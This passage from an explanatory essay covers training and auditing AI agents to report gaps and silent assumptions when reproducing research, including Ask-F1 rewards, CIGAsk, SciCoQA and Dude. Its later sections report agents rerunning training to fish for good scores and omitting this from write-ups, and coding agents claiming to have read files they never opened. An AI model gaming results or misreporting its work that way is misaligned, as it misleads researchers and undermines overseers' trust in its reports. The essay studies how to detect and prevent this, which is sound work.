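The main objection to disclosure is that a long list can hide the important gaps. The social simulations that Downes and colleagues reviewed left about 25 choices open per paper. If an agent lists all 25 in the order it met them, the choice that changes the F1 score from 0.87 to 0.67 may come nineteenth, after the random seed and the name of the output folder. The reader may then know no more than if the agent had disclosed nothing.

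This is a good argument against unsorted lists, but it doesn't justify leaving assumptions out. The agent can put the few that could change the conclusion beside the result and keep the rest in a file. It can start sorting them using Ma and colleagues' distinction between method-defining choices and routine details. Where the agent can easily measure an assumption's effect, as it can with the three kinds of F1, it should rank assumptions by that effect instead.

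The agent may rank the gaps wrongly. The laser builders thought their transformer's inductance was insignificant, and would have put it near the bottom of any list. The full file is therefore worth keeping, so that someone whose own attempt has failed can search it for what the first person thought unimportant. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes a workflow in which the agent keeps such a record as it works. The agent has to write down its assumptions and its reconstruction of the method, and the software doesn't count a result as reproduced until the record links it to a successful run and a comparison with the original paper.

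The most important assumption belongs in the same sentence as the result. For the review classifier, that sentence could be "The F1 is 0.67 if the paper averaged the three categories equally and 0.87 if it pooled the reviews, and the paper doesn't specify which." A reader who stops there won't conclude that the paper was wrong.

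## Training and checking gap reports

An agent is unlikely to report a gap unless its training gives it a reason to, and agents are usually rewarded only for finished work. If the agent guesses an omitted setting correctly in three attempts out of ten, training reinforces everything it did in those three, including choosing the setting without comment. Adding a note about the guess would not increase the reward. With enough training, the agent may just get better at guessing what the task writers usually chose.

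If the training environment included a simulated user who knew the setting, a reward for results alone could still favour asking, since an agent that asked would succeed every time instead of three times in ten. But the reward wouldn't encourage an agent to disclose its guesses, because a silent guess and a stated one would earn the same.

Rewarding questions by the task's final result also takes a lot of compute. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, decided against it because each set of questions would need a full agent run of up to 30 steps, and the result wouldn't show which question had helped. They and several other groups reward the questions more directly, which requires training tasks where the developer knows what is missing.

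### Making gaps on purpose

Developers usually make such tasks by taking a complete procedure, removing one detail and keeping the original as a control. If the review paper had given its cutoff as five words, a developer could make three versions of the sentence stating it.

| Version | Text | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Complete control | "We dropped reviews of fewer than five words." | Carry on |
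| Seeded gap | "We dropped very short reviews." | Report the gap |
| Seeded gap with an irrelevant addition | "We dropped very short reviews with a Python script." | Report the gap |

*Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) made variants like these for 266 questions about images. One question was whether a photo was taken in the first or second half of the year, which depends on where the photographer was. One variant supplied the missing fact, and another added a fact that didn't help. Without the second kind of variant, a model could do well by treating any longer text as complete.

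Removing a detail from a procedure takes care, because the same information may appear in an appendix, a configuration file or an older version of the code. For HiL-Bench, Elfeki and colleagues merged each software project's history of changes into a single change so that agents couldn't find the missing detail there. They also banned placeholders such as "TODO", which would have shown agents where something was missing. The detail also has to matter. A developer with working code can check this by running it with two plausible values and keeping the gap only if the results differ enough to change a conclusion.

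The example questions also need careful checking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had a language model remove information from real software bug reports and write questions about what was missing. They then discarded any question that mentioned something found only in the full report, since a model that saw only the shortened report could not have known to ask it. Training on those questions would have encouraged the model to make things up.

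The control includes the detail that the developer removed from the other version, but it probably has other gaps, because published methods leave out so much. If an agent reports one of those gaps and the scoring program counts it as a false alarm, training will push the agent to ignore real gaps. Someone should therefore read a sample of the reports on controls before the developer treats them all as wrong.

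### Ask-F1 and its training reward

Once the gaps are known, a score for questions has to discourage both silence and pestering. Elfeki and colleagues use Ask-F1, which combines precision and recall in the same way as the F1 in the review classifier:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In their example, a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions. Four of the questions each identify a different gap, so recall is 80% and precision is 8%. Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%, whereas a plain average would be 44%. An agent that found the same four gaps with five questions would score 80%. The formula as written has a small loophole, because a second question about a gap the agent has already resolved still counts as relevant and raises precision.

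Ask-F1 can be calculated only at the end of a task, and it doesn't show which of the agent's questions were good, so Elfeki and colleagues split it into two parts for training. The agent receives +0.3 for each question that targets a real gap, and −0.1 for each one that is irrelevant or repeats one it has already resolved. At the end, it also receives the share of the gaps it found, so finding three out of four adds 0.75. It receives no reward for completing the task.

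Let *h* be the chance that a question hits a new gap. On the per-question part alone, the expected reward is

0.3*h* − 0.1(1 − *h*) = 0.4*h* − 0.1,

which is positive when *h* is above 0.25. Asking therefore pays whenever more than a quarter of the questions hit. The final coverage lowers that threshold. In a task with four gaps, each new gap adds another 0.25, so a hit is worth 0.55 in total and asking pays when *h* is above about 15%.

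Under this reward, the agent that asks 50 questions gets 4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 0.8 = −2.6. The agent that asks five gets 4 × 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.9, and an agent that never asks gets 0. A model that starts out asking very poor questions could therefore learn to stay silent, which carries no penalty. To guard against this, Elfeki and colleagues reward coverage only if the agent finds at least one gap, but an agent that finds none would have zero coverage anyway.

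The penalty for asking a question is also the same for every gap, whether a wrong guess would waste an hour or a week. That does little harm in HiL-Bench, where every gap blocks the task. For ordinary procedures, a developer would have to scale the reward by the likely loss from a wrong guess. Otherwise, the agent will learn to recognise gaps without learning which ones are worth asking about.

Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, on 120 tasks that were either all SQL database queries or all software changes, then tested it on 30 new tasks of each kind. Precision and recall rose on the kind it was trained on, as did the share of tasks it passed in at least one of three attempts. Training on SQL also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, but these gains were smaller.

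They conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty that it can't resolve alone. The transfer does suggest that it learned more than a few tricks for SQL, but the two kinds of task have a lot in common. Each task has three to five gaps, and the same simulated colleague answers only narrow questions in both. The model could have learned to expect about four gaps and to ask about one thing at a time. Because every task had gaps, the experiment also doesn't show how often the trained model would ask when nothing was missing.

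The simulated colleague credits a question with at most one gap, even if it covers several. An agent trained this way may learn to interrupt four times instead of sending one message with four questions, though a busy researcher would usually find the single message easier to answer.

### Imitation followed by a rubric

Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, to write questions about incomplete bug reports. It first learned to imitate 3,000 examples. After this supervised training, it still often asked about things the report already contained, or fell back on questions that would suit almost any bug. They then used reinforcement learning on another 1,000 reports, with a rubric that scores each set of questions from 0 to 1 on four properties:

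1. Few of the questions have answers in the text the model has seen.
2. The questions differ from each other and from those it asks about other reports.
3. The full report contains the answers, so the person who wrote it could probably supply them.
4. The questions target the kinds of information that matter most.

The reward is the average of the four scores. The order of the properties matters because a set that does badly on one gets nothing and isn't scored on the next. Without this rule, the model could do well on the third property by asking for facts that are in both versions of the report.

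For the fourth property, they measured which omissions hurt by removing different kinds of information from reports and running a coding agent on 700 of the altered reports. Missing error messages seemed to do the most damage, so they gave questions about error messages a weight of 0.34, compared with 0.105 for questions about the behaviour the user expected. The estimates overlap considerably, so the exact ranking is uncertain. A similar study of scientific papers could show whether, for instance, a missing scoring rule usually matters more than a missing data filter.

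In the main test, a separate coding agent tried to fix 250 bugs after a simulated user had answered the questions.

| Source of the questions | Questions per bug | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 22.4% |
| Qwen3 8B after supervised training only | 1.5 | 24.2% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Qwen3 8B after both stages | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| No questions, but the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

The trained model recovered three quarters of the loss from the missing information. Its lead over GPT-5 was only three bugs, which means little, but it asked about 40% fewer questions. Training by imitation alone gave almost no improvement. The rate was only 24.4% without the third property in the rubric, so questions that users can't answer seem nearly worthless to the coding agent. The rate was 32.0% without the fourth property.

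Even after both stages, only about 37% of the model's questions asked for something missing from the short report but present in the full one. That figure may somewhat understate how many questions a real user could answer, since users might know more than they wrote. Going by the figure, someone who got three questions could expect to have a useful answer to about one.

### Rewarding the effect of an answer

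*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) measures how much the reply to a clarifying question helps, whereas a rubric relies on a judge's opinion of the question. The paper's method, CIGAsk, trains a model to answer questions about tables and passages, including some ambiguous questions. For example, a user may ask for a company's tax losses when the table has separate figures for 2018 and 2019.

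After each clarifying question, the method calculates the probability that a copy of the model that training doesn't change gives the correct answer, with and without the user's reply. The reward is 0.3 times the natural logarithm of the probability with the reply divided by the probability without it, within limits. If the reply raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the reward is 0.3 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.18. If the reply doesn't change the probability, the reward is zero, even if the question sounded sensible.

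This can't correct a model that never asks, because there are no replies to measure. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus that depends on whether the user's question was ambiguous.

| | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

In a test on 1,952 questions about financial reports, the larger of the two trained models, with 7 billion parameters, asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones. Its final answers scored 0.795 for accuracy, measured by word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 0.581 after supervised training alone. The supervised model never asked a clarifying question, although it had learned from example conversations that included them. When the researchers prompted the untrained model to choose between asking and answering, it asked for clarification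 on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones, which is worse than choosing at random.

Only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so with a 26% false-alarm rate, roughly six out of ten requests for clarification would concern a question that was already clear. Most choices in a well-written procedure are clear too, so an agent with this false-alarm rate would make its useful reports hard to find among the unnecessary ones.

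The method suits seeded gaps, because the developer knows which detail was removed and can measure whether a reply makes that detail more likely. It is harder to use on natural gaps, where the right answer may be unknown.

### Training with a limited number of questions

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to make good use of a few questions. The researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, split each into separate facts, hid between 1 and 15 of them, and rewrote the rest as a short request. The model could ask a simulated user as many questions as there were hidden facts, though it didn't know that number. It then wrote a full description, and its reward was the share of the hidden facts that the description included.

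Training on 290 such descriptions raised the share that Qwen3 8B recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without asking questions, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the original 14.8%, so the gain came from better questions rather than better guesses. The same no-questions test would be useful for checking any agent trained with seeded gaps. If the agent improves without asking, it has probably learned which details the developer tends to remove and their usual values.

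The model was worse at deciding when to stop. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less, depending on its training and the simulated user's patience. That isn't surprising, because it had practised choosing questions but had always asked a fixed number, so it had never practised deciding whether to ask one.

This is also the only one of the four experiments that tested a trained model's questions on people. In 456 rounds, 76 participants described a picture and answered questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.8 questions per round, compared with 4.9 with the original model, and the final images matched the picture somewhat better. Each question was about 21 words longer, but a round took 440 seconds instead of 534. The participants could look up every answer in the picture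 in front of them, which a researcher who didn't write the paper often can't do.

### What an agent may learn instead

All four methods can produce an agent that scores well but is still annoying or misleading to work with. One likely fault is asking for information the text already contains. In an example from Vijayvargiya and colleagues, a question asks for the exit code of a failed build when the bug report already gives it as 1. Their rubric penalises such questions, but it compares them with a short bug report. With a paper, the answer may be in an appendix or the researchers' released code, so the scoring program would have to search those as well.

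HiL-Bench could make this fault worse, because by design only the simulated colleague knows the answers. A model that trains only on such tasks may learn not to search. A developer could prevent this by including tasks where the missing detail is in a cited paper or a configuration file, and giving no credit for questions that a search would have answered.

An agent may also report gaps that don't exist. If every training task has something missing, reporting a gap is always correct, and the agent has no reason to learn to recognize a complete procedure. Adding control tasks with complete procedures addresses this. On those tasks, the best available response should be to carry out the procedure without reporting a gap.

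An agent might also learn to write reports that protect it from blame. If a developer rewards agents for stating their assumptions, an agent could end every report with "Details missing from the paper may have affected these results." That is true of nearly every paper and doesn't help the reader, but it gives the agent an excuse whatever goes wrong. The agent could also ask the user to approve choices it could easily have settled itself, so that the user becomes responsible for them.

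None of the four experiments tested for this, though two have partial defences. HiL-Bench's simulated colleague rejects questions that are too broad, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues penalise questions that would fit many different bugs. A developer could give credit for a stated assumption only if the report names the passage, the choice and a plausible alternative. The reward should still depend on the quality of the work, so that disclosing a careless guess doesn't excuse it.

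Finally, an agent may become good at finding only seeded gaps. Removing a detail from a procedure often leaves traces, such as a later step that refers to the missing value, but a gap that the original writer never noticed may leave none. On IdeaAmbig, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted far more of the incomplete descriptions when the gaps were real than when they were seeded, which suggests that the difference is large.

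None of these methods rewards a model for disclosing its assumptions, either. They reward questions, so a model may learn to ask good ones and still not report what it assumed when no one replies. To train disclosure, a developer could use the same seeded gaps, give the agent nobody to ask, and reward it if its final report lists the choice it made. The reward is reliable only if the developer can check that the listed choice matches the one in the code.

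### Natural gaps and human checks

Developers can seed thousands of gaps, but natural ones are scarce. For *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) searched 10,636 GitHub discussions about research code and 171 reports from people who had tried to reproduce a paper, looking for cases where a paper and its code don't match. After filtering, 92 cases were left, which is too few for most training but enough for a final test.

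GPT-5 was used to add 543 artificial mismatches to the real ones by changing the code of real projects. It then detected 70.0% of the artificial mismatches, while the best of 22 models detected 46.7% of the real ones. GPT-5 may have had an advantage in detecting its own changes, and the artificial set has a different mix of mismatches. Even so, models that did well on one set generally did well on the other (correlation 0.94). Artificial mismatches therefore seem good enough for choosing between two models, but the score on real ones is a better guide to how much the chosen model will miss.

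Both sets rely on a language model to judge whether a reported mismatch is the one on the list, and such judges need checking too. Baumgärtner and Gurevych compared two possible judges with their own decisions on 1,039 reports. One scored an F1 of 87.5% and the other 70.0%, although the two judges agreed closely with each other (91.9%). Checking the judges only against each other would not have shown which was better. Elfeki and colleagues checked HiL-Bench's simulated colleague against human labels and found a precision of 97% and a recall of 91%, so the simulated colleague occasionally turned away a good question.

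A judge that works from a list also counts a valid report as a false alarm if the problem isn't on the list. Baumgärtner and Gurevych therefore checked 224 reported mismatches, from 20 papers, that matched nothing on their list. Of these, 94% of the reports from Gemini 2.5 Pro were valid, compared with 86% from GPT-5 and 67% from GPT-OSS 20B. Valid gap reports on papers are likely to be miscounted in the same way, so a false-alarm rate means little until someone who knows the subject has read some of the alarms.

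It helps to run the same agent on the complete and incomplete versions of each procedure and compare how often it reports the gap. An agent that reports a missing cutoff for "very short" reviews in 90% of incomplete versions and 85% of complete ones has mostly learned to mention cutoffs. If the rate for complete versions is 5%, the agent is reading the text to see whether it gives a cutoff.

### Comparing the code with the paper

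After the agent finishes, a reviewer can look for silent assumptions by comparing the code with the paper and with the agent's list of assumptions. For the review classifier, the comparison might look like this.

| The code | The paper | The agent's list | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses three categories | Three categories | Not mentioned | Follows the paper |
| Drops reviews under five words | "Very short" reviews | Five-word cutoff | Stated assumption |
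| Computes macro F1 | "F1" | Not mentioned | Silent assumption |
| Trains for 8 epochs | 10 epochs in one place, 5 in another | 10 epochs | False report |

Language models can do part of this work. In Baumgärtner and Gurevych's SciCoQA, a model receives a paper and its code and lists the important mismatches. The code may do something different from the paper, leave out a step the paper describes, or contain an important step the paper doesn't mention. In one example, the paper describes adjusting a network's signals with two computed numbers, but the code first squeezes both numbers into the range from 0 to 1. SciCoQA doesn't count ordinary bugs, or default settings a user can change to match the paper.

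The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found the 46.7% of real cases mentioned above. Models did worse when the paper and code were long. They did worst on important steps that appear only in the code, as many silent assumptions do. A model can use the paper as a checklist for the code, but it has no such list for finding what the paper leaves out. The code contains hundreds of details that no paper would mention, and the model has to work out which of them matter.

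*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a paper against its code in both directions. One group of agents extracts claims from the paper and looks for the code that implements them. Another looks in the paper for notable steps from the code. The system drops steps that have little to do with the paper's contribution. Code that compresses a model's numbers to save memory, for example, is essential in a paper about compression but trivial in most others.

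The table shows how it did on SciCoQA's 92 real cases, using GPT-5.4.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58.7% | 91.5% |
| Several agents checking both directions, without Dude's safeguards | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Dude | 80.4% | 93.7% |

Dude found 74 of the 92 cases, and its biggest gains were on steps missing from the paper. It used only 7% more text than the single agent. Its precision figure leaves out valid mismatches that weren't on SciCoQA's list. On 20 recent papers, where the researchers judged every report, Dude made 45 valid reports and 3 invalid ones, while a single agent made 29 and 3. Nobody knows how many mismatches those papers contain, so the test doesn't show how many both systems missed.

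One of Dude's safeguards would interfere with an audit for silent assumptions. Papers often describe a step in general terms, and the agent that reads the code may assume one specific version and report a mismatch when the code uses another. Dude's agents therefore discuss each finding for up to two rounds and withdraw it if the text doesn't support the specific reading. This is sensible for checking whether the code contradicts the paper. But if a paper says "F1" and the code computes macro F1, Dude should report no mismatch, because macro F1 is a valid reading. A system that audits an agent's assumptions would have to report that case unless the agent had listed the choice.

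These tests also used code that people had written, mostly for their own papers. An agent's code for someone else's paper is often shorter, which may make it easier to check, but it may be harder to check if the model checking it makes the same assumptions as the model that wrote it.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych warn that a missed mismatch gives false assurance, whereas a person can discard a false alarm. Recall is therefore relatively more important in an audit than in questions during the work, since nobody is waiting on the audit to take the next step and a reviewer can go through its list in one sitting. Even with Dude's recall, an audit would miss about one in five mismatches, so a clean audit shouldn't count as proof that the agent disclosed everything.

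### Checking what the agent says it did

Code shows which choices the agent kept but not what else it tried. In an October 2026 experiment, the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that neither came close to a recent human method and that both overstated their results in their write-ups. When the agents struggled, they reran almost identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 said its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints."

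Sol's write-up left out the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them briefly and for only some of the scores. Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear how little those methods contributed, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. The problem was what they omitted, and the researchers had to check every result themselves. An agent that can leave out reruns it knew would inflate its score can also leave out an assumption.

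The same thing happens in routine work. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared the agents' final reports with records of the files they had opened. In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Runs in which the agent made such a claim missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that covered every file.

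A gap report such as "the paper gives no cutoff" is a claim about a search, so a reviewer needs a log of the agent's work to check it. If the agent never opened the appendix, the report is worth much less, even if the claim is true. A reviewer can also use the log to see whether an agent tried all three kinds of F1 and reported only the one that matched the published score. Software outside the agent's control should keep the log, because the agent could leave things out of a log it kept itself.

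Checking only the final paper is not enough. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories found integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers that AI agents had written. Only three of the nine agents produced a submission that passed the integrity review.

A reviewer could check a few of the agent's claims at random instead of reading the whole log. For a claim such as "searched the released code" or "trained for 10 epochs", they would look for the matching command and output. If several claims are false, the rest of the report needs a full check. Developers can do the same during training and withhold the reward when a claim doesn't match the log, so that agents aren't rewarded for listing assumptions they made up afterwards.

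### Effects on real research

These experiments measured whether agents ask better questions, fix more bugs or recover more hidden facts, nearly always with a simulated user who knows the answers. None measured whether a reporting step improves final scientific results in real use. In real research, the procedure's author may never reply, and the person who receives a careful report may read only the headline result.

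A direct test would require a gap report before expensive steps in a randomly chosen half of a few hundred real reproduction jobs. Both halves would get the same agents, computing time and access to the original researchers. Experts who didn't know which half a job came from would judge whether its conclusion was right. The test would also have to count the hours people spent answering questions, because a small gain in accuracy might not be worth a large amount of their time.

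The value of disclosure would be easier to test, since it depends on readers. Researchers could show one group of readers a report that gives only the review classifier's F1 score, 0.67. A second group would see the same score with a sentence explaining that the paper didn't specify which F1 it used and that a different choice gives 0.87. Comparing how many readers in each group conclude that the paper was wrong would show the sentence's effect.
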